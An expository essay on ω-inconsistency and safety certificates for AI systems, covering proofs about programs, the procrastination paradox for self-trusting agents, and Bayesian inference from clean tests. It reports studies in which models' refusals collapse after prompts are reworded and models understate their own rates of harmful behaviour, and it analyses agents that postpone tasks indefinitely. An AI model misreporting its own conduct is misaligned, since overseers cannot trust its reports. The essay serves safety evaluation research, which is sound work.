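An engineer submits a variant of the earlier program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1, changed to erase the disk if it reaches a number that encodes such a proof. She asks whether the program erases the disk at number 0. The assistant answers no and supplies a proof, which the checker accepts. The same happens for number 1, number 500 and every other number she tries. Then she asks whether the program ever erases the disk. The assistant answers yes and supplies a proof, which the checker also accepts because the answer follows from the axioms.

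She asks at which number the program erases the disk. The assistant searches for a number and a proof that the erasure happens there, and the search never ends. She asks whether it happens before the program reaches one million, and gets a proof that it doesn't. She asks about ten million and gets the same result. Her notes now contain "at some point" and "not before ten million", which don't contradict each other, and trying larger numbers won't produce a contradiction.

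She makes progress only when she looks at which axioms the proof of "yes" uses. The checker can list them, and one is "PA is inconsistent". Without that axiom the proof fails, but the assistant can still prove its answers about individual numbers.

Logicians have also derived ω-inconsistent theories from principles whose faults are much harder to spot than that axiom's. Some of these are theories of truth, which add the word "true" and rules for its use to a theory such as PA. *Visibility Theory* (2026) recounts that McGee described a consistent but ω-inconsistent theory of truth in 1985, and that Friedman and Sheard proposed a more substantial one in 1987. McGee's argument uses the principle that if every instance of a statement about numbers is true, then the universal statement is true. The same idea makes the ω-rule attractive, but here it helps produce a theory that becomes contradictory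 when the ω-rule is added. An engineer checking a list of axioms for false ones might well overlook this principle.

### Which proofs the engineer can rely on

T has a false axiom, but the engineer doesn't have to throw away everything the assistant has proved. Any claim it has proved of the form "this program never does X" is true, provided that a finite check settles each case.

To see why, suppose a consistent theory contains basic arithmetic, and so proves the result of every finite calculation. Suppose it also proves "for all x, S(x)", where S is a finite check, but this claim is false. Then the check fails for some number k. The theory proves "not S(k)", because this is the result of a finite calculation, but it also proves S(k), which follows from the universal claim. This contradicts the theory's consistency, so the universal claim must be true. Kang and Kim use this argument to show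 that a proof of a program's safety can be trusted if the theory used is consistent, whereas theorems of other forms generally require a sound theory.

The argument does not work for Σ1 claims. If "some x fails" is false, the theory proves S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on, but no finite number of these contradicts the claim. For example, T is consistent but proves the false Σ1 claim that the program erases the disk.

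Π2 theorems can also be false. Suppose the engineer changes the program so that it answers each customer's request only after the search for a PA proof of 0 = 1 succeeds. T proves that the search succeeds and therefore that every request eventually gets an answer, but the program never answers any of them. If the engineer relies on this proof, she will wait forever. An agent that relies on a similar proof about its own future actions can postpone a task forever.

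The harm depends on what the engineer asked. Suppose a consistent theory with basic arithmetic is ω-inconsistent about a finite check S, meaning that it proves S(n) for every n but also proves that some case fails. Each S(n) is true, since otherwise the theory would also prove "not S(n)" by calculation. The theorem that some case fails must therefore be false. If the engineer asked whether a program is safe in every case, this theorem is a false alarm, which may lead a company to reject a safe program or spend weeks looking for a fault that isn't there. When the question is whether something eventually happens, the same kind of false theorem can reassure the engineer that it will when it never does.

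Salehi proves that any theorem of an ω-consistent theory is true if it has the form Π3, "for every x there is some y such that every z passes a given finite check", or a simpler form.

| What the theory proves | If it is consistent | If it is ω-consistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It never leaks (Π1) | True | True |
| Some input makes it leak (Σ1) | Possibly false | True |
| It eventually answers every request (Π2) | Possibly false | True |

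ω-consistency is more than the engineer needs for the last two rows. It is enough that the theory proves no false Σ1 claim. A proof that every request eventually gets an answer yields, for each request, a proof that this request does. If all those Σ1 theorems are true, so is the Π2 claim.

Some ω-inconsistent theories are reliable about the existence of faults. Salehi constructs ω-inconsistent theories whose Σ1 theorems are all true, and does the same for claims with any fixed number of alternations between "some" and "every". The ω-inconsistency of those theories involves more complicated statements, whose individual cases no finite check can settle.

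### The preface paradox

Version C's view may seem merely modest. It resembles the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965. An author has checked every page of a book and believes each one is correct, but writes in the preface that the book must contain an error somewhere. Most people find the author reasonable.

The usual explanation is that the author is fairly sure of each page but not completely sure of any. If a book has 300 pages and each independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The author may also remember that readers found mistakes in earlier books.

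Read as flat assertions, the author's beliefs are worse than version C's because they contradict one another. The book has finitely many pages, so "page 1 is correct", "page 2 is correct" and so on, together with "some page has an error", form an inconsistent set of 301 statements. Version C's view covers an endless list of inputs and contains no contradiction. But the author's beliefs are sensible as estimates, since small doubts about each page can add up to a large doubt about the whole book. This defence doesn't work for a theory like T, which proves each S(n) outright and so leaves no doubt about single cases to add up.

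An evaluator should therefore find out whether a system presents its answers about single cases as proved or as likely. Suppose a chat assistant answers, about each prompt, that it would very probably refuse, and answers, about all prompts together, that some prompt would probably get past it. This is the author's position, and for a chat assistant it is likely to be the correct estimate. It would be a mistake to mark it down as incoherent, or to train it to give a more confident answer. (With infinitely many cases, probabilities raise difficulties of their own.)

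### How far the idea fits trained models

ω-inconsistency is a property of theories, and a theory proves everything that follows from its axioms. The assertions of a trained model aren't closed under deduction in this way. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports inconsistent answers even about whether one thing comes before or after another. In one kind of error, the model works out how B stands to A, and then swaps the names without reversing the relation.

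*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that several leading models gave inconsistent verdicts on slightly different scenarios when instructed to judge by a single school of ethics.

The same problem appears in stated probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes an experiment in which models gave their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. These figures should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was about 198% to 315% when they presented the options as the model's own answers, and about 135% to 243% when they presented them as the user's.

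These are ordinary inconsistencies, and four questions are enough to find one. They make it pointless to apply the definition of ω-inconsistency directly to everything a model asserts. If an evaluator took all of the model's assertions as axioms, the resulting theory would contain a contradiction and therefore prove every sentence. It would be ω-inconsistent, as every inconsistent theory is, so the evaluator would learn nothing from the label.

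If a model clears an input in one conversation and asserts in another that some input fails, the two answers may not belong to one view. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the base model, a single instance of it given a particular text, and the model in a particular persona. The researchers let models reason for a while, split the run into branches, and elicited beliefs in each branch separately. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on.

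To apply the idea to a trained model, an evaluator can fix the model version and the opening instructions, and count an answer as the model's assertion only if it stays the same when the question is repeated and reworded. Even then, finitely many questions can't establish that the model would answer correctly about every input. We know that T proves every S(n) without going through the list, because a calculation settles each one, but we have no such guarantee for a learned system. The evaluator could at most report that the model asserted that each of, say, 500 sampled inputs passes and that some input fails, but supplied neither a failing input nor a bound. No published experiment appears to have looked for this pattern in a trained model, so applying ω-inconsistency to such models is an analysis rather than an empirical finding.

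### Experiments on cases and generalisations

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have measured whether models' answers about single cases agree with their general statements. Most of the disagreements they report are the reverse of version C's. The model gives a general rule, often a correct one, and then gets individual cases wrong. This is easier to detect because a single case can contradict a universal rule.

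In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They asked the models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as a slant rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that asked it to produce or edit an example. It also got about 28% of yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example wrong, while guessing would get 50% wrong.

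Newer models show a similar gap on a different task. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, used puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few coloured grids shown before and after a transformation. They asked models to write the rule as a program and also to apply it in other ways, such as judging whether a new pair of grids obeys it. They then took 20 puzzles with non-trivial rules on which GPT-5.4 had passed every part, and gave it ten more rounds on each. It failed at least one round on 15 of the 20, but the results of the programs it had written did not change, even with up to 10,000 additional test grids. In this experiment, the model's general statement of a rule was more reliable than its own handling of cases.

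(One of their figures invites overreading. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer elsewhere, the answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time on the public puzzles. But a wrong answer has to disagree with a program that is right about that case. They counted a program as correct if it passed the puzzle's own few examples, so agreement was possible only where the program went wrong on a new grid. The figure shows that most of the mistakes didn't come from faithfully applying a slightly faulty program.)

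The experiment closest to a safety certificate is an audit of models' own rules. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to state their policy on each of 45 categories of harmful request. If a model said it refuses all such requests without exception, Mittal wrote the policy as a universal claim, "for all x in this category, refuse x". Mittal then tested the same models in fresh conversations, without showing them the stated policies, and collected 47,496 observations.

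| Model | Categories with an "always refuse" rule | Share of cases that matched those rules | Refusals of the original harmful prompts | Refusals after rewording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 32% | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 26% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 21% | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 78% | 94% | 75% |

These models' behaviour refuted their general claims, but they didn't contradict themselves in words, because the cases are actions rather than assertions. The exact figures deserve some caution because many of the verdicts were decided by a list of 48 refusal phrases, which can miss unusually worded refusals and so may exaggerate the drop after rewording. Mittal also used DeepSeek-V3.1 both as one of the four models and as the judge that classified the policies and settled unclear replies. Still, o4-mini shows that the mismatch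 varies a great deal between models, although it gave no usable policy for 13 of the 45 categories.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models predicted their own behaviour poorly even when asked for a rate instead of an absolute rule. It covered nine evaluations of behaviour and models from six companies and laboratories. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, across various school subjects. Asked to predict its own rate in each subject, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every one. Across all nine evaluations, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Large recent models were not detectably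 better at describing themselves than small ones. When the questions were about harmful behaviour, models gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation behind a model's answer to one prompt contains the facts about that answer, and training can teach the model to report them, but that no single computation contains a rate across many situations. If that is right, "are you ever unsafe?" is harder for a model to answer than any question about a single prompt.

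*The Quine Test* (2026) reached a similar result. The researchers gave one model's self-description to a second model, which made 110 forced choices, and compared these with the first model's choices. The general description raised agreement by less than 0.01 over a generic prompt on the paper's scale. A list of the first model's answers to the 110 questions carried information that the general description had lost, and raised agreement by 0.097.

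Other experiments found much better agreement. In a rule-learning task in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), 96.3% of the labels a model gave to objects matched the rule it had reported. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In *The Quine Test*, a model given its preferences by an explicit policy wrote a self-description that reproduced them nearly as well as the policy text did. In these experiments, one fairly simple rule or tendency accounted for the cases. A chat assistant's refusals may not follow anything so uniform, which would explain why its general statements match them less well, though none of these experiments isolates the cause.

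A certificate depends more on whether a claim is proved or merely asserted than on differences between models. If a consistent theory proves the correct result of every finite calculation, its proof that something never happens is reliable even if the theory is ω-inconsistent, because the theory would also prove any counterexample and so contradict itself. A chat assistant may calculate wrongly or contradict itself, so its assertion that it never reveals a password lacks this support. If the assistant wrote a formal proof of the claim, and an independent checker accepted it from consistent axioms, the evaluator could rely on the proof without trusting the assistant.

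## Agents that rely on their future selves: the procrastination paradox

An agent can safely rely on a proof from consistent axioms that something never happens. But to plan ahead, it also needs to know that certain things will eventually happen, including some of its own future actions. In 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were studying agents that act only on formal proofs. They found a natural-looking design in which every agent can prove that a later one will do a task, but none ever does it.

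The original note is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). Fallenstein and Soares give the example in a form that needs very little logic in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

### The button

The agent's only goal is for somebody to press a certain button at some time, no matter when. At step 0, the agent can press the button or leave it. If it doesn't press the button, an identical agent (or the same one a moment later) faces the same choice at step 1, and so on without end. "Agent n" is the agent at step n.

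Each agent follows a cautious rule and presses the button unless it has a verified proof that some later agent will press it. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, a component that need not be trusted suggests an action together with a proof, and a simple verifier checks the proof. If the check fails, the agent takes a default action, which here is to press the button.

Agent 0 can now reason as follows:

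1. Agent 1 follows the same rule, so either it presses the button or it has a valid proof that some agent after it will.
2. If agent 1 presses, a later agent than agent 0 has pressed.
3. If agent 1 has a valid proof that some agent after it presses, then some agent after it does press.
4. Either way, a later agent presses, so agent 0 may leave the button alone.

Agent 1 can reason in the same way about agent 2, and agent 2 about agent 3.

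| Step | Does the agent have a valid proof that a later agent presses? | What it does | Has anyone pressed so far? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Yes | Leaves the button | No |
| 1 | Yes | Leaves the button | No |
| 2 | Yes | Leaves the button | No |
| 1,000,000 | Yes | Leaves the button | No |
| Every later step | Yes | Leaves the button | No |

An auditor who checks at each step whether the agent followed its rule will record a pass every time. The auditor can also never use the log to refute the claim that an agent eventually presses the button, because that is a Σ1 claim.

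### Trusting a successor's proofs

The mistake is in the third line of the argument, which moves from "agent 1 has proved it" to "it is true". Suppose the first agent uses a theory U and its successor uses a theory V. The first agent needs U to prove, for every formula φ, the statement "for all n, if V proves φ(n), then φ(n)". These statements form the trust schema, and U trusts V if U proves all of them. The agents with the button are identical, so U and V are the same theory, and U would have to trust itself.

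Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic. It states that if U proves "if U proves φ, then φ", then U already proves φ. One proof adds "not φ" to U as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that U does not prove φ. It therefore proves its own consistency, because a contradiction derived from U and "not φ" would give a proof of φ in U. By Gödel's second theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so U and "not φ" do lead to a contradiction, and U proves φ.

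If U trusts itself, this applies to every φ, including 0 = 1. An agent using such a theory could justify any action, including leaving the button unpressed.

The agents could instead use a theory that people already accept, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove in general that what it proves is true, so the third line of the argument fails and agent 0 presses the button. This is the right result here, but the same limitation stops the agent from justifying plainly safe rewrites, such as one that leaves its way of checking proofs unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares, following Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, call this the Löbian obstacle, and they warn that any solution must not bring the paradox back.

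The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that doing so is better than continuing unchanged. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that continuing unchanged means running an inconsistent verifier. Such a verifier might approve any plan, including the best one, so the machine can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better. A similar problem arises outside MIRI's models. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when applied to agents that reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two replacements.

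*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduced Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work, defends requiring proofs from an agent despite these difficulties, on the grounds that small risks add up when an agent modifies itself many times. If each modification has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them without one is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Testing each new version on sample problems adds such a risk at each step, whereas a proof from true axioms does not.

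### An endless sequence of theories

One way around Löb's theorem is to give successive agents different theories. The lowest theory is ZFC, and each of the seven theories above it adds trust in the one directly below. An agent that uses the top theory can hand over to a successor that uses the next one down. After seven handovers, the current agent has plain ZFC and can't justify another delay, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory as a general solution because the agent can rewrite itself only seven times.

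An endless sequence of theories T0, T1, T2 and so on, in which each trusts the next, would remove the limit, because no theory would have to trust itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed such a sequence in 2013, and *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) presents a similar one by the logician Albert Visser. In Visser's sequence, Tn trusts T(n+1) as long as no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a version of set theory slightly weaker than ZFC. If such a number turned up, the sequence would drop to a weak theory of arithmetic and stop there. If ZF is consistent, this never happens, so every theory trusts the next.

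The strange condition makes it possible to show that T0 is consistent if ZF is. ZF can prove that if ZF were inconsistent, T0 would contain only finitely many layers of trust on top of sound arithmetic, and would therefore be consistent. If T0 were inconsistent, ZF could prove that by a finite calculation. ZF would then also prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

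Now let agent n use Tn, and let F(n) be the claim "some agent after agent n presses the button". Tn proves F(n) for every n, by the argument that agent 0 used:

1. Tn proves that agent n+1 either presses or has a valid proof of F(n+1) in T(n+1), because this follows from the agent's program.
2. Tn trusts T(n+1), so it proves that F(n+1) is true if agent n+1 has such a proof.
3. In both cases some agent after agent n presses, so Tn proves F(n).

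A fixed routine can write this proof for any n. Each agent runs the routine, verifies the proof and does not press the button.

Here the property S(n) is "agent n does not press the button". Every agent runs a program that finishes, so a finite check settles S(n) for each n, and T0 can prove S(0), S(1) and every further instance by calculation. But T0 also proves "some agent presses the button", so it is ω-inconsistent, as is every other theory in the sequence.

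This makes T0 like the theory that led the engineer to wait for a disk erasure that never came, except that nobody added an axiom as obviously false as "PA is inconsistent". T0's designers only wanted each agent to accept its successor's proofs.

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013) describes the theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence as consistent but unsound. The button argument shows the stronger result that they are ω-inconsistent. This agrees with Łełyk and Walsh's remark that Visser's theories are not 1-consistent, meaning that they prove some false Σ1 claim. A theory with basic arithmetic that proves such a claim is ω-inconsistent, because it also refutes every instance of the claim by calculation.

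### Trusting a successor about some claims only

Fallenstein repairs the sequence by having each theory assume less about later ones. In the new sequence, Tn is PA plus the axiom that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T(n+1) is consistent. PA can check whether any particular n encodes such a proof, so Tn proves that T(n+1) is consistent. An argument like the one for Visser's sequence shows that all these theories are consistent if ZFC is. They are then also sound, because the extra axiom of each theory asserts only that the next one is consistent, which is true.

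Consistency is enough to trust a theory's proofs of Π1 claims, because a consistent theory with basic arithmetic can't prove a false one. Tn can carry out this reasoning about T(n+1), so if agent n+1 proves that a plan never leads to disaster, agent n can accept the conclusion. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", provided that a finite calculation settles whether the world still exists at time t. Agents with such a goal can hand over to successors indefinitely. Their theories get weaker, but by the usual measure of strength the decline stops after finitely many steps.

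An agent in this sequence can't use the argument for leaving the button unpressed, because "some later agent presses the button" is a Σ1 claim and Tn establishes the soundness of T(n+1) only for Π1 claims. If an agent found some other proof that a later one will press the button, the proof would be correct because the theories are sound, so some agent presses the button either way.

Endless trust can work for some "eventually" claims as well as for "never" claims. Łełyk and Walsh report a result of Pakhomov and Walsh that a computer program can generate an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves only true Σ1 claims and proves that the next one does too. Any Π2 claims these theories prove, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", are also true. For claims one level more complicated, no such sequence exists.

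| Kind of claim | Example | Can a program list an endless sequence of theories that are right about such claims and trust the next about them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Π1 | No agent ever does harm | Yes |
| Σ1 and Π2 | Some agent eventually presses the button | Yes |
| Σ2 and Π3 | From some step onward, no agent does harm | No |

The paradox can't return in the middle row, although it seems to. If a theory proves only true Σ1 claims, and it proves that a later agent presses the button, then a later agent does press it. So some agent in such a sequence must fail to complete the argument for leaving the button unpressed, and press it.

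The reason is the fixed routine that wrote out the proofs. Every theory in the sequence could prove that this routine finishes, so agent n could prove that agent n+1 would either press the button or have a valid proof. When all the Σ1 claims proved by the theories in a sequence are true, no routine of this kind can give every agent its proof that the next theory is trustworthy. If one did, the button argument would work at every step and prove something false. Agents can therefore in principle trust later theories' proofs that something eventually happens, but a designer can't combine that trust with a provably reliable method of producing the proofs. Fallenstein's sequence has both for Π1 claims.

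### Whether the paradox matters for real agents

No real agent faces infinitely many steps, so it's fair to doubt that failing an infinite puzzle is a serious defect. The argument for leaving the button unpressed also resembles an induction with no base case. It shows that the job gets done if the next agent ensures that it does, but it never reaches an agent that has to do the job itself. This problem goes away if the order of successors is well-founded, so that no chain of handovers can go on forever. The seven theories above ZFC have such an order, and so does any system with a countdown.

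A deadline has the same effect. If the goal is that someone presses the button by step 100, agent 100 can't prove that a later agent will press it in time, so it presses the button itself. But agents 0 to 99 can all prove that someone will press it by the deadline, so they don't, and the plan depends entirely on agent 100 working correctly. The task gets done in theory, but a designer would probably want the plan to allow for failures in the agents' reasoning.

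Discounting, or giving less weight to later results, removes even this delay. Suppose pressing at step t is worth 0.99^t. Pressing now is worth 1 and leaving the button is worth at most 0.99, so agent 0 presses. Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting also helps with the logic. To compare two plans, an agent can add up the first plan's results to some cut-off, add the most that could still come afterwards, and check that the sum is at least the second plan's total at any other cut-off. Each check is finite if the quantities are computable. "The first plan is at least as good" then becomes the Π1 claim that the check succeeds for every pair of cut-offs, and agents can trust one another about it indefinitely.

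But discounting changes the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, all the steps after step 1,000 together carry less than one part in 20,000 of the total weight. This may be fine for a delivery schedule, but someone who wants an AI system to keep people safe indefinitely might not accept that a disaster after step 1,000 hardly counts.

A countdown also limits how many times the agent can hand over, whereas the research aimed for agents that could keep improving themselves without a limit fixed in advance. As for the complaint about infinity itself, a person who hears the button problem sees immediately that somebody has to press the button, so a formal model of reasoning that doesn't capture this leaves out something people understand. This is a good reason to distrust a design whose safety argument relies on every successor's proofs, though I would not take it as evidence that deployed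 agents will procrastinate forever.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that real agents won't reason about the physical world by formal proof. They still expect the problem to arise in other settings, because the informal argument requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning enough. They also note that a system using probabilities instead of proofs has almost the same fault.

### Other ways to trust a successor

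Some proposals reduce what the first agent has to take on trust. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) argues that giving a second agent general permission to act is harder to justify than accepting its judgement about one particular action. It suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

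Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, places trust in a separate proof checker. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change to the running system, but the change takes effect only if it comes with a proof that the checker accepts. In Amin's example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The checker accepts a change that gives meaning to expressions that previously had none, but rejects one that would double every numerical result, because existing programs would then behave differently. The system can even change the rules for accepting changes, but only through another checker one level up. Amin leaves some questions open, including how repeated changes to these rules affect the proofs.

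*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), the most direct successor to the MIRI work, studies agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. These agents maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The paper defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

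Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. If outcomes depend only on the agent's outward actions, this agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. The proof is short, but they find the result unsatisfying because the agent has already decided everything its successor will do. The hard case is trusting a successor whose choices the first agent can't predict.

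For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they need a further assumption, roughly that the actions making up a good overall plan also look good individually. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent then trusts itself largely because it assumes its own decisions are good. They also look for weaker assumptions, and present all the results as preliminary sketches. The definition also concerns only what the first agent prefers, given its own probabilities, so an agent that was wrongly certain that some successor would press the button could be content with successors that never do.

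## Degrees of belief in each case and in all cases together

Evaluators seldom prove anything about a learned system. Testing gives them degrees of belief, such as "almost certainly safe on the next prompt" and "probably not safe on every prompt", and a learned system can also output its view as probabilities. ω-inconsistency strictly applies only to what a theory proves, but under the basic laws of probability, someone can be certain of each case and still disbelieve the claim about all of them.

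### The Gaifman condition

Probabilities are finitely additive if, for any two claims that can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this to an infinite list of claims, no two of which can both be true.

Take the claims "input 0 is safe", "inputs 0 and 1 are safe", "inputs 0 to 2 are safe" and so on. Each asks at least as much as the one before, so their probabilities never rise, and they approach some limit. The universal claim implies every one of them, so its probability can't be above that limit. The Gaifman condition, which the logician Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964, requires the two to be equal:

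P(for all x, S(x)) = the limit of P(S(0) and S(1) and … and S(n)) as n grows

If probabilities are only finitely additive, the universal claim can have a lower probability than the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer finite lists of cases. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) gives an example that uses a model with non-standard numbers, in which S holds of everything except one of those numbers. A person who puts all their probability on this model gives probability 1 to S(0), S(1), S(2) and every finite list of cases, but probability 0 to the universal claim. This is the probabilistic counterpart of ω-inconsistency, and version C of the password assistant would answer this way if asked for probabilities. Someone who splits their probability evenly between this model and one where S holds everywhere is still certain of every finite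 list but gives the universal claim probability 1/2.

### De Finetti's lottery

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same numbers without non-standard models. He imagined a lottery with one ticket for every whole number, where every ticket has the same chance of winning. That chance can't be more than 0. If it were one in a million, for example, two million tickets would have a total chance of 2. So each ticket has chance 0, although some ticket is certain to win. If S(n) means "ticket n loses", every S(n) has probability 1 and "every ticket loses" has probability 0.

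These chances are finitely additive but not countably additive, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0 and the total should be 1. The example with the non-standard model does satisfy countable additivity. Hutter and colleagues prove that when probabilities range over all models, finite additivity implies countable additivity. This follows from the compactness theorem, by which an infinite list of mutually exclusive claims can cover another claim in every model only if finitely many of them already do. "Ticket 0 wins", "ticket 1 wins" and so on don't cover "some ticket wins", because in some models the winner is a non-standard number.

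One can exclude the pattern by requiring the Gaifman condition directly, or by fixing the cases as 0, 1, 2 and so on and requiring countable additivity over them. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, argue that fixing the cases is enough by itself. This seems wrong if probabilities need only be finitely additive, because de Finetti's lottery has a fixed list of tickets and still violates the condition. Their proof uses a lemma that introduces countable additivity.

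There are good arguments against holding beliefs like those in the lottery. Someone who thinks each ticket has no chance would see nothing wrong with promising, for free, to pay £1 on every ticket if it wins. Whichever ticket wins, they lose £1. Or suppose Ann and Bob each draw a ticket from a separate lottery of this kind, and Ann sees that hers is number 17. Only 18 tickets are numbered 17 or lower, and Bob had no chance of drawing any of them, so she is certain that his number is higher. She would be just as certain whatever number she saw, and Bob, looking at his own ticket, is certain that hers is higher.

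De Finetti's side can reply that nobody makes infinitely many bets. Hutter and colleagues mention a related objection, that real experience is always finite and so the infinite rule is never needed. They answer that results about the infinite limit are usually easier to get first and can be sharpened afterwards. Another objection is that countable additivity forces a person to treat some possibilities as more likely than others. If exactly one prompt leaks the password, then for some number N the evaluator must be 99% sure that the leak is among the first N prompts on the list, even with no reason to expect it early rather than late.

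For a safety certificate, beliefs about the list of inputs should satisfy the Gaifman condition. Any leaking prompt is an ordinary one, so a long enough finite list includes it. An evaluator who is certain that no finite list contains a leaking prompt therefore has no remaining case that could justify doubting the universal claim.

### What a thousand clean tests predict

Suppose an evaluator draws test cases at random from real use of the assistant and assumes that each case fails independently with the same unknown probability r, the failure rate. Under this assumption, results on tested cases are evidence about untested ones. S(n) now means that the nth case drawn is safe, so "S(n) for all n" means that every case users will ever produce is safe, which is a weaker claim than safety on every possible prompt.

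The evaluator also needs a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible values of r before testing. The simplest is uniform, with r as likely to lie in one stretch between 0 and 1 as in any other of the same length. If the failure rate is r, the chance of k clean cases in a row is (1 − r)^k, and averaging this over the uniform prior gives 1/(k + 1). To find the chance that the next m cases are clean after n clean tests, divide the chance of n + m clean cases by the chance of n:

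P(next m cases are all safe) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses the same ratio with other priors to assess software such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant. With m = 1, the formula is Laplace's rule of succession.

| Cases still to come | Chance that all are safe, after 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 clean tests |
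| --- | --- | --- |
| The next one | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| The next 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| The next 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| All of them, without end | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator's probabilities satisfy the Gaifman condition, although near-certainty about the next case and 0 for all cases together may look like version C's view. As m grows, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) falls towards 0, which is the probability the evaluator gives the universal claim. No single case has probability 1, and the small doubts add up, as they do for the author who expects an error somewhere in the book.

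The two views differ on long runs of cases. Under version C, the next million cases are certain to be all safe, and so are the next billion. The evaluator with 1,000 clean tests puts the chance that the next million are all safe at 0.001. The evaluator can also give a bound on how many cases will pass before a failure, while no such bound can be derived from an ω-inconsistent theory. By the formula, there is a 50% chance of a failure within the next 1,001 cases and a 99% chance of one within the next 99,099.

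To examine a system's stated probabilities, then, one can ask about blocks of ten, a thousand and a million cases as well as about one case and all cases. Steadily falling answers suggest ordinary doubt. If the answers stay at 100% for every block and then collapse for "all", the system's stance, as read from its probabilities, has the faulty pattern. (Models that can't make four options add up to 100% may of course show no clear pattern.)

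### Giving "never fails" some probability in advance

The uniform prior spreads belief over all failure rates from 0 to 1, so it gives the single value r = 0 probability 0. At any rate above 0, an endless run of cases eventually contains a failure, so the universal claim also has probability 0 before any test. Updating on evidence multiplies this prior probability by some factor, so the probability stays 0 even after a trillion clean tests.

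An evaluator who thinks the assistant might be perfectly safe should therefore put some prior probability q on "never fails" and spread the remaining 1 − q uniformly over the failure rates. If the assistant never fails, n clean tests are certain. Otherwise their probability is 1/(n + 1), as before. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of "never fails" after n clean tests is

q/(q + (1 − q)/(n + 1))

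A run of n clean tests multiplies the odds that the system never fails by n + 1, so 1,000 clean tests raise odds of 1 to 99 to roughly 10 to 1.

| Prior probability of "never fails" | After 1,000 clean tests | After 10,000 clean tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two evaluators with the same 1,000 transcripts can therefore report 99.9% and 0.1% confidence in the same universal claim without either making an arithmetic mistake.

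Hutter and colleagues prove more generally that, as clean cases accumulate, the probability of a universal claim approaches 1 exactly when its prior probability is above 0 and the Gaifman condition holds for that claim. This is because, after n clean cases, the claim's probability is its prior probability divided by the prior probability of those n cases. That fraction approaches 1 only if the numerator is above 0 and the denominator falls toward it. Suppose someone splits belief evenly between "never fails" and the model with one failing non-standard number. Every test passes on either hypothesis, so the denominator stays at 1 and the probability of "never fails" stays at 1/2, however many tests are run.

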